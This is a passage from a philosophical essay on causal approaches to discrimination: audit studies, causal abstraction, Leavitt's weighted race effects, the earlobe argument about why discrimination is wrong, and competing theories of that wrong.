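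Requiring perceptions to be accurate also fits badly with audit studies. Their applicants are fictitious and have no race, so employers' perceptions of their race are neither accurate nor mistaken. Weinberger could drop the requirement and keep the rest of his theory, because manipulating signals only requires that names generally track race. The name Jefferson would still work as a signal because most people who have it are Black, even though the fictitious applicant is not.

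## Two models that keep race as a cause

An analyst who tests perceptions, components or signals does not have to say what race itself causes. Two newer proposals keep race as the cause, and both accept the thick view that social facts are part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues use a different kind of causal model. Leavitt keeps ordinary experiments but questions the comparison researchers draw from them.

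### A bird that pecks at red

Most people on both sides of the debate assume that an analyst must put every relevant variable into one model. Mossé and colleagues reject this assumption, and they explain why with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red, whatever the shade. When it pecks at a crimson object, one can say that it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Both claims seem true, and each belongs to its own causal model:

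- **Low-level model:** shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) → pecking
- **High-level model:** color (red or blue) → pecking

An alignment is a function that maps values in the low-level model to values in the high-level one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

One can align any model with any other, so an alignment proves little unless it is also causally consistent. Suppose someone repaints the crimson object cyan. An analyst can work out the result in the low-level model, where the bird stops pecking, and then translate that result into the high-level model. Or she can first translate "crimson to cyan" into "red to blue" and then work out the result in the high-level model. If both routes give the same answer for every possible change, the high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level one, and the analyst can treat red as a cause. If the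 bird pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, the models would fail this test, because making an object red would have no single result.

A standard model cannot contain both color and shade. It would violate modularity, because nobody can turn an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. Using two models avoids this problem because each contains only one of these variables, which an analyst can change without changing the rule by which the bird pecks. Changing the shade from crimson to cyan still changes the color from red to blue, but modularity only concerns variables within the same model.

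### From shades to races

For race, the low-level model contains attributes such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling, work and neighborhood. A theory of race supplies the alignment, which assigns combinations of these attributes to races and ignores unrelated attributes, such as age. Race causes an outcome if changing a person's race, by changing the attributes that make it up, would change the outcome. A thick constructionist can therefore treat colleges and neighborhoods as part of race and still ask what race causes.

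An audit study adds a second alignment, which discards everything about a person that is not on the résumé. Many different people could have the same résumé. Most of those who could have sent the one headed "Greg" are white, and most of those who could have sent the otherwise identical one headed "Jamal" are Black. If both alignments are causally consistent, then

P(callback | do(white)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé)).

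The left side is what the researcher wants to know, and the right side is what she can measure.

One might object that if race is partly a social position, then getting interviews is part of race. Mossé and colleagues answer that the decision under study cannot be part of the applicant's race yet, because the employer has not made it.

They do not claim that the equation holds for any actual audit. It can reveal discrimination only under two assumptions:

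1. There is an alignment between race and its constituents that is at least approximately consistent, so that the effect of a name is informative about the effect of race.
2. The résumés correspond to groups of people whose treatment it makes moral sense to compare.

The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. With certain schools and jobs listed, Greg's résumé might describe a large and ordinary group of white people, while Jamal's describes few or no Black people. Mossé and colleagues think a study can still be sound when the group is unusual. An auditor who believes that Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates can reasonably compare the two, but the study's conclusion then depends on the case for that moral belief. Finding no difference proves even less, because another morally relevant comparison, such as one between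 graduates of the schools that Black and white students typically attend, might still reveal discrimination.

### Changing someone's race and changing what race is

Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two causal conditions for discrimination. Under attribute discrimination, a person suffers discrimination only if she would not have been treated worse had her race alone been different. She moves from one racial category to another, while race itself stays as it is. Under norm discrimination, she suffers discrimination only if she would not have been treated worse had race itself been constituted differently, which in the model means changing the alignment.

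The same distinction applies to sex. Suppose the invented university admits applicants by department alone and rejects a woman who applied to History. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man applying to History. But if mathematics had no association with men, she might have applied to Maths and got in. An analyst who holds department fixed would find no attribute discrimination, but the case could still meet the condition for norm discrimination.

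Norm discrimination is close to what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hoped to capture with constitutive diagrams. Mossé and colleagues do not choose between the two conditions. Activists were already running audits to find attribute discrimination in the 1950s, so statisticians did not just invent it. But several legal theorists think antidiscrimination law targets the norms.

Norm discrimination is much harder to test, because no auditor can send applications to a society with different norms. Race could also have been constituted in many other ways, and someone has to choose one for the comparison. The condition is also very broad, since an employer could meet it while applying the same rule to everyone, for example by requiring a qualification that segregated schools seldom offer. But the condition is only a necessary one, so showing that this employer discriminates would take further argument.

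### Whether race has uniform effects

Mossé and colleagues expect a correct theory of race to supply a largely consistent alignment, because the alignment would follow a real relation between race and its constituents. This seems too optimistic. As the total cholesterol example showed, something can have known constituents and still not have uniform effects.

The invented university has the same problem if an applicant's choice of department is part of what constitutes their sex. There are then four ways to turn a male applicant into a female one, and they give very different results.

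| Change | Chance of admission before | Chance after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in Maths to woman in Maths | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Man in History to woman in History | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Man in Maths to woman in History | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Man in History to woman in Maths | 30% | 55% | −25 |

Strict consistency would require the same fall in every row. Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, which requires the average effect to be close to almost all of the individual effects, but no average is close to both 30 and −25. An analyst could restore consistency by treating women in Maths and women in History as separate categories, but the model would then have four kinds of applicant and no variable for sex.

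This suggests a general difficulty for thick accounts. The more constituents race has, the more likely some of them are to affect decisions in their own right, as education affects hiring, and the less uniform the effects of race will be. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that someone will have to combine the varying effects into one, and that doing so requires a view about why discrimination matters.

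How uneven the effects of race are is largely an empirical question. The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks they are uneven enough to justify withholding judgment on whether race is a cause. His agnosticism is about the evidence, so race could still be a cause. He gives the example of race's effect on income in the United States. The category "Black" includes recent Nigerian immigrants, many of them highly educated, as well as descendants of people enslaved in America, whose families lost property and were shut out of schools. An estimate of the effect of being Black combines these different histories, and a different mix would produce a different estimate.

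In later work, Tolbert allows that race may have stable effects within limited settings. That may be enough for an auditor, who only has to know whether race has a uniform effect on one kind of decision. In Kline and colleagues' large experiment, callbacks did not detectably differ between first names associated with the same race and sex. This is some evidence that employers treat different "shades" of a race alike, at least when names are the signal. The experiment can't show whether they would also treat different colleges or neighborhoods alike.

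Tolbert's other reason for agnosticism is a lack of overlap between groups. To separate the effect of race from that of wealth, a researcher needs Black and white people at each level of wealth, or in symbols

P(race = r | X = x) > 0

for every race r and every combination x of the traits X that she controls for. Extreme inequality can leave some combinations empty. In the slave states before the Civil War, for example, enslaved people could not hold the positions that many white people held, so nobody could compare the two groups in those positions.

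One reply is that race affects wealth, so a researcher who wants to measure the whole effect of race should not control for wealth. Tolbert answers that on an account like Haslanger's, wealth and status also help to form races. Constructionists of this kind then face a dilemma, because the more thoroughly a society turns groups into races, the harder it becomes to learn what race causes in that society.

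The lack of overlap is a serious obstacle for anyone working from records, but a smaller one for experimenters, who can write a résumé with any combination of name, school and address. Mossé and colleagues accept that audits also face a version of the problem, since matched résumés may correspond to hardly any real people. The researcher can still measure the difference in callbacks, but has to explain why that comparison matters.

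Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, call the abstraction proposal "empirically untested". They work in the opposite direction, using an algorithm that groups people by their likely outcomes. In data from a job-training experiment, it grouped many young people who had received the training with young people who had not, which suggests that the training made little difference to them. An ordinary regression supported this. Training raised earnings by about $2,900 more for participants above the average age than for younger ones.

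Huang and colleagues also apply the algorithm to data on newspapers and redlining, but they don't test whether race is a cause. They prove that one can always find some grouping with approximately uniform effects. This does little to support the view that race is a cause, because the resulting groups need not be races.

### A family of race effects

Leavitt does not require race to have uniform effects. On this approach, each row of the table above is a legitimate comparison, and the researcher decides how much weight to give each kind of applicant. One of Leavitt's examples is a study of hiring in France in which every applicant was of Senegalese origin and only the religion suggested by the résumé varied. Public debate in France is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group.

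Let y_i(z, v) be the response of decision-maker i to a file with race z and other traits v. Nobody's race changes in this setup. The decision-maker simply receives one file or another, and an effect of race is any difference

y_i(1, v) − y_i(0, v′),

where v and v′ may be the same or different. Write ȳ(z, v) for the average response over all decision-makers. The all-else-equal effect compares files that differ only in race, and gives each set of traits v the same weight, ρ(v), for both races:

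All-else-equal effect = Σ_v [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v).

The within-race effect uses a separate set of weights for each race, q₁ and q₀, which follow the distribution of traits within that race:

Within-race effect = Σ_v ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ_v ȳ(0, v) q₀(v).

Both formulas work for sex in the invented university, with men as 1, women as 0 and department as the only other trait. With equal weight on the two departments, the all-else-equal effect is

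0.5 × (60 − 55) + 0.5 × (30 − 30) = 2.5 points.

If men and women instead keep their own application patterns, the within-race effect (here a within-sex effect) is the whole gap in admission rates, 51 − 37.5 = 13.5 percentage points.

Mixed effects lie between these two. The researcher divides the traits into those she holds fixed, f, and those she leaves free to vary with race, g:

Mixed effect = Σ_f ρ(f) [Σ_g ȳ(1, f, g) q₁(g | f) − Σ_g ȳ(0, f, g) q₀(g | f)].

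For example, if teachers write less warmly about girls, an analyst could compare men and women who apply to the same department but let their letters of reference differ as they typically do.

The all-else-equal effect needs one set of weights for both groups, which is awkward when the groups overlap little. Leavitt imagines that 60 percent of Black arrestees come from a disadvantaged neighborhood and have an extensive prior record, while 5 percent have neither feature, and that these figures are reversed for white arrestees. The remaining 35 percent of each group have exactly one of the two features. A researcher who compares only these people leaves out most of each group, but including everyone means giving weight to profiles that are rare in one of the groups. The within-race effect avoids this problem, so in an experiment it doesn't need the kind of overlap that worries Tolbert.

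Leavitt shows that sound causal inference does not require the all-else-equal comparison, although researchers usually defend the comparison on that ground. Suppose a researcher marks as Black a quarter of the files with neither feature and three-quarters of those with both. She can still estimate any of these effects without bias, provided that every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file and that prosecutors receive some of every kind she needs. She averages the responses to each kind of file, then applies her chosen weights. The estimates would be biased if prosecutors who bring charges more readily also received more of the files marked Black.

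The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish whether each of these quantities is an effect of race or sex. Even if the university forbids the Maths department to consider sex, the within-race formula gives an effect of 12 points (51 − 39). If choosing History is part of being a woman in that society, one could say that the university is harder on women by being harder on History. Otherwise, it is natural to call the 12 points an effect of department.

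### Hispanic voters and a candidate's accent

Leavitt uses a campaign experiment to show that the choice of effect can reverse a study's conclusion. In the experiment, published in 2024, Zárate and colleagues asked a national sample of Hispanic adults to listen to a recorded speech by a fictional state representative and rate him. A written introduction called him either Josh Martin, "who is White", or Josué Martínez, "who is Latino". One actor recorded all the speeches, some entirely in English and others with two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. The ratings combined trust, liking, intention to vote for him and feeling represented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

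Leavitt compares the two candidates using only the speeches that include some Spanish. The weights come from 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House of Representatives who aired Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
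| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
| Common weight | 48% | 52% |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic is −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), which shows no preference for the Hispanic candidate. The within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15).

The 0.10 in the table arises because respondents preferred the native accent whichever candidate used it, and real Hispanic candidates use it far more often. When the two candidates had the same accent, they received nearly identical ratings. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters do reward a Hispanic candidate who campaigns in Spanish with the accent Hispanic candidates usually have. Someone who thinks of accent as separate from ethnicity would say that these voters reward good Spanish, which also fits all the numbers.

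The result for the all-else-equal effect also depends on leaving out the English speeches. Zárate and colleagues asked respondents which race they thought the candidate was. Leavitt uses the answers to estimate the effect of perceived race among respondents whose perception depended on the name and label. The estimate is the effect of the name and label on ratings, divided by their effect on the share of respondents who perceived the candidate as Hispanic. It is 0.14 for the English speeches, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20, and indistinguishable from zero for both kinds of Spanish speech.

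The name and label changed perceived race for about 86 percent of those who heard the English speech, which implies that they raised the speech's average rating by about 0.12. If all three kinds of speech were given equal weight, the all-else-equal effect would therefore be about 0.04, not −0.01. So preference for a Hispanic candidate seems to vanish when both candidates speak some Spanish, but the experiment doesn't show that it vanishes whenever language is held fixed.

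### Whether descent settles membership

All these effects depend on Leavitt's premise that actual or presumed descent determines a person's race. Only under that premise can a researcher pair either race with any set of other traits. Sen and Wasow describe race as a bundle of sticks. In those terms, the traits are the sticks and membership in the race is the string around them.

Some thick constructionists seem close to granting this premise. Leavitt quotes Hu's statement that racial categories are marked by "phenotype and supposed ancestry". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe a white arrestee as "unexpected" in Brownsville, which makes sense only if someone can be arrested there and still be white. But the two also hold that racial and nonracial features together constitute race, and others would reject the premise outright. The role of class in Brazilian racial classification also counts against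 it.

The word "presumed" causes a further problem, because people presume someone's descent partly from the traits that are supposed to vary independently of it. In the campaign experiment, the text said that Josh Martin was white, but 35 percent of respondents took him for Hispanic when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, compared with 8 percent when he spoke only English. When the Hispanic candidate had an American accent, 35 percent took him for white.

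Leavitt can reply that the estimate based on perceived race is designed for such cases. But with that estimate, a researcher no longer chooses which traits vary with race. A name may make a candidate seem more foreign or more working-class as well as Hispanic, and the estimate includes the effects of whatever respondents associate with the name.

The premise probably holds for most hiring audits, where employers can easily imagine a Black or a white applicant with any of the listed schools and jobs. It is less likely to hold for traits that help determine a person's race, as housing does on Paul Taylor's account. Mossé and colleagues don't need the premise, because their alignment allows a change in housing or class to change someone's race. But they do need race to have roughly uniform effects, an assumption Leavitt doesn't need. A thick constructionist who wants to keep race as a cause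 therefore has to accept either that race has roughly uniform effects or that membership is separate from the traits that go with it, and both claims are debatable.

### Deciding what to compare

Neither proposal determines which comparison a study should make. For Mossé and colleagues, a researcher should first decide which attributes constitute race, because she should vary only those attributes to change it. But she may also hold some of those attributes fixed. For example, an auditor can regard dress as part of gender and still send a man and a woman to interviews in the same clothes, if she thinks employers should treat the two applicants alike.

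Leavitt reaches a similar position. If race is only membership, the all-else-equal effect compares the whole of one category with the whole of another. On a thick view, the all-else-equal effect leaves out much of what race is, which favors the within-race effect. Even then, a researcher may want to hold some traits fixed because they justify different treatment. In a study of police force, for example, she might compare civilians who match on whether they openly carry a weapon, but let their dress and neighborhood vary with race, because neither is a legal reason to use force.

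Research on health care already works this way. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined a racial disparity in care as a difference not caused by patients' clinical needs, preferences or access to care, or by the appropriateness of treatment. Following this idea, McGuire and colleagues adjusted racial groups to have the same distribution of health, because poor health is a good reason to receive more care. They left each group's distribution of income and education unchanged, because they didn't consider poverty a good reason to receive less. This is a mixed effect, and the researchers could choose to measure it without deciding whether poverty is part of race.

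Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have argued that nobody can study the effects of race without making moral judgments. Leavitt agrees that moral judgments often guide which effect a researcher chooses to study, but holds that estimating the chosen effect requires no further moral judgments. This concedes something important to the critics, because most of the dispute is about which effect to choose. In the invented university, an analyst who reports 2.5 points has treated choice of department as a legitimate reason for admitting fewer women, or as something separate from sex. To defend 13.5 points as the measure of discrimination, she would need to argue that the university should be held responsible for the difference between its departments.

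Leavitt does not say which conception of discrimination corresponds to which effect. The paper suggests that, until someone works this out, researchers either report several effects or choose one and defend the view of race it assumes.

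## Why the wrong of discrimination may depend on what the category is

Anyone who says that the invented university discriminates, whether by 2.5 points or by 13.5, needs some idea of what is wrong with treating women that way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that explaining this wrong requires first saying what it is to be a woman. They support this by comparing sex with a trait that has no social importance, attached earlobes, which join the side of the head instead of hanging free.

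### The earlobe argument

An admissions officer might reject applicants with attached earlobes because a boy who had them bullied her as a child. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that she may be acting wrongly. She may have a duty to judge applicants on their academic promise, and perhaps nobody should have to hide or surgically alter their ears to suit her. But neither objection concerns the social standing of people with attached earlobes, since almost nobody else cares about earlobes.

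Their argument runs as follows:

1. Rejecting an applicant for her earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but rejecting her for her sex is a different kind of wrong.
2. The physical traits cannot explain the difference, because earlobes and sex characteristics are both just features of the body.
3. The social position and social meaning of sex can explain it. (Social meaning is the set of expectations, associations and standing that a society attaches to a category.)
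4. This position and meaning are part of what makes sex the category it is.
5. Therefore, nobody can explain what is wrong with sex discrimination without saying what constitutes sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this a transcendental argument. Its premise is that sex discrimination deserves special concern, which most readers already accept, and its conclusion is about what sex must be like for that concern to make sense.

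The comparison with earlobes causes trouble for the familiar explanations that discrimination is wrong because it is based on a trait people do not choose, or on one that is irrelevant to the decision. People choose neither their sex nor their earlobes, and neither is relevant to how well someone does mathematics. The legal philosopher John Gardner went further and denied that people have any general duty to be rational, so on his view deciding on an irrelevant basis does not in itself wrong anyone. Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, find this plausible even for hiring.

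Now imagine a society in which schools and parents steer children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. As adults, these people mostly apply to humanities departments, and others see them as suited to that kind of work. Rejecting them from a mathematics department because of their earlobes would be much more like sex discrimination. Their ears are the same in both cases, so the moral difference must come from the social facts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that having attached earlobes would now include being treated as a certain type of person, as well as having a certain kind of ear.

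Dr. Seuss told a similar story in *The Sneetches*, in which creatures with stars on their bellies despise those without. Kohler-Hausmann notes that the US National Research Council used this story in 2004 to explain the causal definition of discrimination. A star suits that purpose because one can imagine stamping it on any Sneetch and seeing how the others respond. But a star is as trivial as an earlobe, and excluding Sneetches without stars is objectionable because of how Sneetches with stars treat them in general. So the story illustrates Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point at least as well as it does the causal definition.

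Conversely, suppose that every social difference between men and women disappeared in the society around the invented university, but the Maths department still favored men by 5 percentage points. A causal model would still show the same direct effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the effect would not have the same moral character, because a preference for men would then be more like the officer's dislike of earlobes.

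Kohler-Hausmann applies this reasoning to economists' distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, an employer is willing to give up money to avoid a group. In statistical discrimination, he uses group membership as a sign of something else, such as productivity. She argues that a distaste for a group is discrimination, rather than just an odd preference, only in a society with systematic differences between groups, and that these same differences make statistical discrimination possible.

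### Part of the category or part of its setting

The earlobe society is good evidence that social facts help explain why discrimination is wrong, but much weaker evidence that those facts are part of the category. Tripling the price of water is worse in a drought than in a wet year. The drought explains the moral difference, but water is the same substance in both.

A thin constructionist can say the same about earlobes. An anatomist would sort people into the same two groups in either society. In one society, people with attached earlobes face obstacles in many parts of life, so a further rejection wrongs them more seriously. But the example doesn't show that these obstacles are part of what it is to have attached earlobes. They could be effects of how people respond to the trait, or circumstances in which the officer makes her decision.

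Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would point to what the decision-maker is acting on. A professor who prefers men for mathematics is usually acting on a widely shared idea of what women are like, not on anybody's anatomy. The social meaning of sex does seem to guide his decision, but a meaning can guide what people do without being part of the thing that has it. For example, some hotels have no thirteenth floor because guests think thirteen is unlucky, even though being unlucky is not part of what the number is.

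Race supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view better than sex does. People would have different reproductive anatomy even if nobody attached any importance to it, whereas without slavery, colonization and segregation, people might never have divided humanity into the present races. Kohler-Hausmann emphasizes this history, but practices can create a category without being part of what the category is, just as the money used to found a college is not part of what makes it a college.

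Thick constructionism also risks circularity. Singh and Wodak point out that if suffering anti-Black discrimination is what makes someone Black, then being Black cannot explain why they suffered it. In the talk *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) describes a related tension in social science. Most scholars think race explains patterns of inequality and is also defined by them, but a cause is supposed to make a difference when other things are equal. A thick constructionist can avoid the circle by separating past from present. The exclusion of Black people from good schools in earlier decades may be part of what race is now, and it can help explain why an employer rejects a Black applicant today. This works for a single decision, but it is less clear how race could explain the whole pattern of inequality that defines it.

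If the social facts belong only to the setting, the earlobe argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody can explain what is wrong with sex discrimination without describing how a society treats men and women. That is enough to show that a causal effect of sex does not by itself prove a serious wrong, but the argument from modularity requires the social facts to be part of sex. If they are only its effects or its setting, an analyst can represent them with separate variables.

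### Discrimination as a thick ethical concept

Kohler-Hausmann also argues from what people mean when they call something discrimination. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished thin ethical concepts, such as *bad* and *right*, from thick ones, such as *coward*, *lie* and *brutality*. Calling an act bad expresses disapproval but barely describes the act, whereas calling it brutal both describes and condemns it. Applying some thick concepts, such as chivalry and piety, also requires a lot of knowledge about a society.

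In Kohler-Hausmann's view, discrimination is a thick concept of this socially demanding kind. She defines it as an action or practice that acts on or reproduces an aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Choosing someone for a bad reason, or arresting someone out of meanness, is not enough. US law allows plenty of mean and irrational behavior, and if discrimination were only irrationality, it would be hard to explain why the state prohibits only some irrational classifications.

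To apply this definition, one needs a theory of which categories divide a particular society and what they consist of. One also needs a theory of what is fair in hiring, policing or some other area, given what the categories are. Kohler-Hausmann leaves both theories open and argues only that nobody can detect discrimination without them.

In one of her examples, an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says he did so because she needs physical accommodations to do her job, not because she is pregnant. Calling this pregnancy discrimination requires knowing that pregnancy involves physical changes that create such needs. It also requires a moral view about what employers owe workers with those needs. Someone who knew about these changes but thought employers owed pregnant workers nothing extra would not object to the dismissal.

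In another of her examples, a police officer stops a white driver for speeding but doesn't give the driver a ticket because the driver is white. The driver's claim "if I had been Black, I would have gotten a ticket" describes how the police treat two kinds of people. To call this discriminatory, one also has to think that the police should treat both kinds alike. That judgment still doesn't settle whether they should give everyone a ticket or let everyone go.

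### Separating description from evaluation

Many philosophers think that a thick concept can be divided into a description and a judgment. R. M. Hare held a view of this kind. On this view, "cruel" might mean something like "causing suffering willingly", with disapproval added. Others, including John McDowell, doubt that the descriptive part can stand alone. They argue that people who did not understand why anyone objects to cruelty could not tell which new cases count as cruel.

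Describing an act without judging it seems easier with discrimination than with cruelty, because the word "discrimination" already has a neutral use. A director who considers only women for the role of Ophelia is selecting by sex, and most people see nothing wrong with it. Several leading theorists, including Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson, define discrimination without saying that it is wrong and then ask what makes it wrong when it is. If they are right, a causal test could establish that an employer treated people differently because of sex, and a moral theory could then judge whether that was wrong.

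Kohler-Hausmann's own examples seem to allow this. In the speeding case, the claim about how the police treat people comes before the moral judgment. Her two-part theory also separates what a category is from what is fair. She does insist that one can work out what is fair only in light of what the category is, but that is a claim about which question to answer first, and it does not show that the two are inseparable.

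Her stronger point is that values also affect how one describes the treatment. If the police arrest Black people more readily, the prosecutor who gives equal weight to the prior arrests of Black and white people treats them alike under one description and differently under another. Deciding which description matters is partly a moral judgment.

Defenders of causal tests can accept that whether something counts as a signal of race depends partly on normative questions about discrimination. Weinberger does, but thinks causal tests can still detect discrimination once those questions are answered. Similarly, a government makes a value judgment when it sets a poverty line, but how many people fall below it is then a matter of fact.

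### Hu on normative facts and causal structure

Lily Hu thinks values have a deeper role than this. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, her article *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* challenges the common view that causal relations are purely natural and contain nothing moral. She argues that for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. Her argument centers on a puzzle about how audit studies manage to test whether race or sex is a cause.

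Suppose teachers write less warmly about girls than about boys, and an auditor sends a university invented applications from a man and a woman. She gives both applicants equally warm letters of reference, because she considers the letters separate from sex and wants to isolate the effect of sex. Another auditor lets the letters differ in the typical way, because she thinks that receiving cooler praise for the same ability is part of being a woman in that society. The two auditors may disagree about whether sex affects admission. If only a moral view about what women are owed can settle which of them is right, then the causal fact of whether sex affects admission depends on a moral fact.

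A defender of the usual view would say that the auditors have measured two different quantities. Each has a definite value, as the all-else-equal and within-race effects do. Moral views help the auditors choose which quantity to measure, but they don't affect the result. On this account, "sex affects admission" is ambiguous until someone says which comparison it refers to.

This reply explains audit studies at least as well as Hu's thesis, without making causation depend on morality. But people who go to court want to know whether they lost a job because of their sex, and they expect one answer. If there are several effects of sex and a moral view has to select one, a causal finding can no longer settle the case without relying on that view. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) makes a similar point about quantitative research, arguing that even the most careful experiment rests on assumptions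 about what race is and what makes racial discrimination a distinctive wrong. Hu suggests in *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* that lawyers are drawn to simplified empirical methods because these seem to offer a way around moral and political disputes.

In *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025), Hu argues that people who try to settle whether sex caused an outcome end up assuming what they set out to prove. Kohler-Hausmann's pregnancy case may be an example. The employer says that the need for accommodations, not pregnancy, caused the dismissal. Someone who replies that this need is part of being pregnant settles the causal question only by assuming what the employer disputes.

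### Racialized groups without races

Skeptics about race have their own reason to doubt that the wrong of discrimination depends on what constitutes the category. They think there are no races for social facts to constitute, but they still regard racial discrimination as a serious wrong. They usually explain this by saying that people have *racialized* certain groups, that is, treated them as races whether or not they are. Singh and Wodak quote the philosopher Joshua Glasgow, who says that anti-Black discrimination targets people "who have been racialized as black".

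Singh and Wodak defend this explanation with the example of Jamal, an applicant whom an employer rejects because he believes Jamal is Black. If Jamal is white, like the applicant named Jefferson, the employer's belief is enough to explain the rejection. The same belief must therefore be enough if Jamal is Black, so his actual race adds nothing to the explanation.

They then extend this argument to what makes the rejection wrong. On some theories, it is wrong because the decision-maker is prejudiced, on others because of the message the decision expresses, and on others because it harms the victim. The white Jamal faces the same prejudice, the rejection demeans Black people in the same way, and he too loses the job. So whichever theory is correct, it can explain why the rejection is wrong without mentioning his actual race.

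US courts have disagreed about real cases of this type. Nathanial Burrage, a Black man who worked for FedEx Freight, sued the company after his coworkers harassed him with anti-Mexican insults. In 2012 a federal court in Ohio sided with FedEx, ruling that Title VII does not cover discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's national origin. Other courts have protected people in Burrage's position. Singh and Wodak think the Ohio ruling is implausible as a moral view, because it implies that harassers escape blame if they get their victim's background wrong.

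One might object that rejecting the Black Jamal is worse, because he is likely to face similar treatment throughout his life. Singh and Wodak agree, but they deny that his actual race makes it worse, because people can be systematically mistreated as members of a group they do not belong to. For example, Sikhs in the United States often face anti-Muslim harassment, and may suffer some forms of it more than Muslims do, because attackers look for turbans and beards.

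This is a strong argument against the claim that the wrong must depend on what constitutes a race, but social facts remain just as important. If only one employer in the country disliked people he took to be Black, and nobody else cared about the classification, he would resemble the officer who dislikes attached earlobes. An actual employer's attitude is different because many people share it and act on it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could therefore restate their view in the skeptic's terms by saying that explaining the wrong requires an account of what it is to be racialized as Black.

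Singh and Wodak also caution that their argument may not apply to gender. A skeptic about race can say that racial classification is based on a mistake about biology, but hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake to believe there are women.

### How much theories of the wrong require

The leading theories of wrongful discrimination differ in how much they require anyone to know about a category.

Eidelson's theory places the fewest requirements on the category. He thinks that people discriminate whenever they treat someone less favorably because they see her as different in some way, and the difference can be anything, including her earlobes. He argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect, for example by giving too little weight to someone's interests or by failing to treat her as an individual who makes her own choices. An officer who cares less about applicants with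 attached earlobes disrespects them, just as one who cares less about women does. Eidelson can therefore deny the first step of the earlobe argument, since the two rejections may be wrong in the same way, and still say that sex discrimination usually does more damage.

Lippert-Rasmussen focuses mainly on socially salient groups, where perceived membership affects how people interact in many settings. Groups defined by sex are salient in this sense, but groups defined by their earlobes are not. In his view, discrimination is wrong when it is harmful. Applying this theory requires knowing whether people pay attention to a category in many parts of life and how much a decision harms someone. It makes no difference whether the category consists only of bodily traits.

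Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as less than equals in a way that has the power to put them down. Whether an act demeans depends on its social context, not on what the person intended. A school principal demeans students by seating them by race, but not by seating them by the first letter of their surnames. According to Singh and Wodak, Hellman has called irrational treatment without the distinguishing features of discrimination "mere irrationality, pure stupidity", which fits the earlobe officer well. Her theory is close to Kohler-Hausmann's because it requires detailed knowledge of social meaning. But Hellman is concerned with the meaning of the *act*, and an act can demean women whether or not its meaning is part of what a woman is.

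Sophia Moreau recognizes several wrongs of discrimination. One is subordination, which consists in giving some groups less power, authority and consideration than others across a society. Another is the loss of what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without constantly having to treat one's race or sex as a burden. A third is the denial of access to goods that people need in order to be equals. Her account of subordination requires a full description of a group's social position, so it is the closest match for Haslanger's definition of a woman. If Haslanger is right, a practice that subordinates women helps to maintain the category itself. But if being a woman is only a matter of biology, the practice subordinates women just as much, and Moreau can object to it on the same grounds.

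So none of these theories depends on the claim that social facts are part of the category. Three of them depend on social facts of some kind, but they differ on which ones. It may be a mistake to look for one wrong that all wrongfully discriminatory practices share. Singh and Wodak quote Moreau's remark that these practices "vary enormously".

### Unfair treatment of men and white people

A theory that explains the wrong of discrimination by a group's low social position has difficulty when the victim belongs to a high-status group. T. M. Scanlon restricts discrimination of this kind to actions that disadvantage members of groups that have suffered widespread denigration and exclusion. An employer who rejects a white applicant out of a private dislike of white people may be acting badly, but he is not discriminating in Scanlon's sense. The case of the man whom the retail chain refused to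 consider for a sales job shows that US law has no such restriction.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can treat his case as sex discrimination without saying that men have a low position, because the social meaning of sex includes expectations about men too. If the shop staff thought that customers would find a man out of place, they acted on one of those expectations. Whether this was wrong depends on the moral part of the theory. One could argue that it was, because the same set of expectations keeps many women in low-paid sales work and out of better jobs.

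This explanation works when the treatment of the man is connected with the treatment of women. Singh and Wodak mention a clearer case, in which Richard Loving, a white man, broke Virginia's law against interracial marriage. The law existed to keep white people above everyone else, but it wronged Loving as well as his wife. The employer's private dislike of white people is harder to explain this way, because it has no obvious connection with a wider system. Someone who thinks it is wrong in the same way as other race discrimination will find Eidelson's theory more attractive, since the employer may be showing the same disrespect. Lippert-Rasmussen can also count it as wrongful discrimination, because white people are a socially salient group and the applicant has been harmed. Hellman would have more trouble, since the rejection may not have the power to demean him. Moreau could say that he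 loses some deliberative freedom if he has to plan around his race, but one rejection is unlikely to make him do so.

### A meaningless trait across a whole labor market

Hiring software can create the opposite difficulty by seriously harming people over a trait that has no social meaning. Suppose a program that analyzes video interviews gives lower scores to people with attached earlobes because of an accident in its training data. Nobody has noticed, and there is no stereotype about such people. But most large employers use the program, so applicants with attached earlobes cannot find work.

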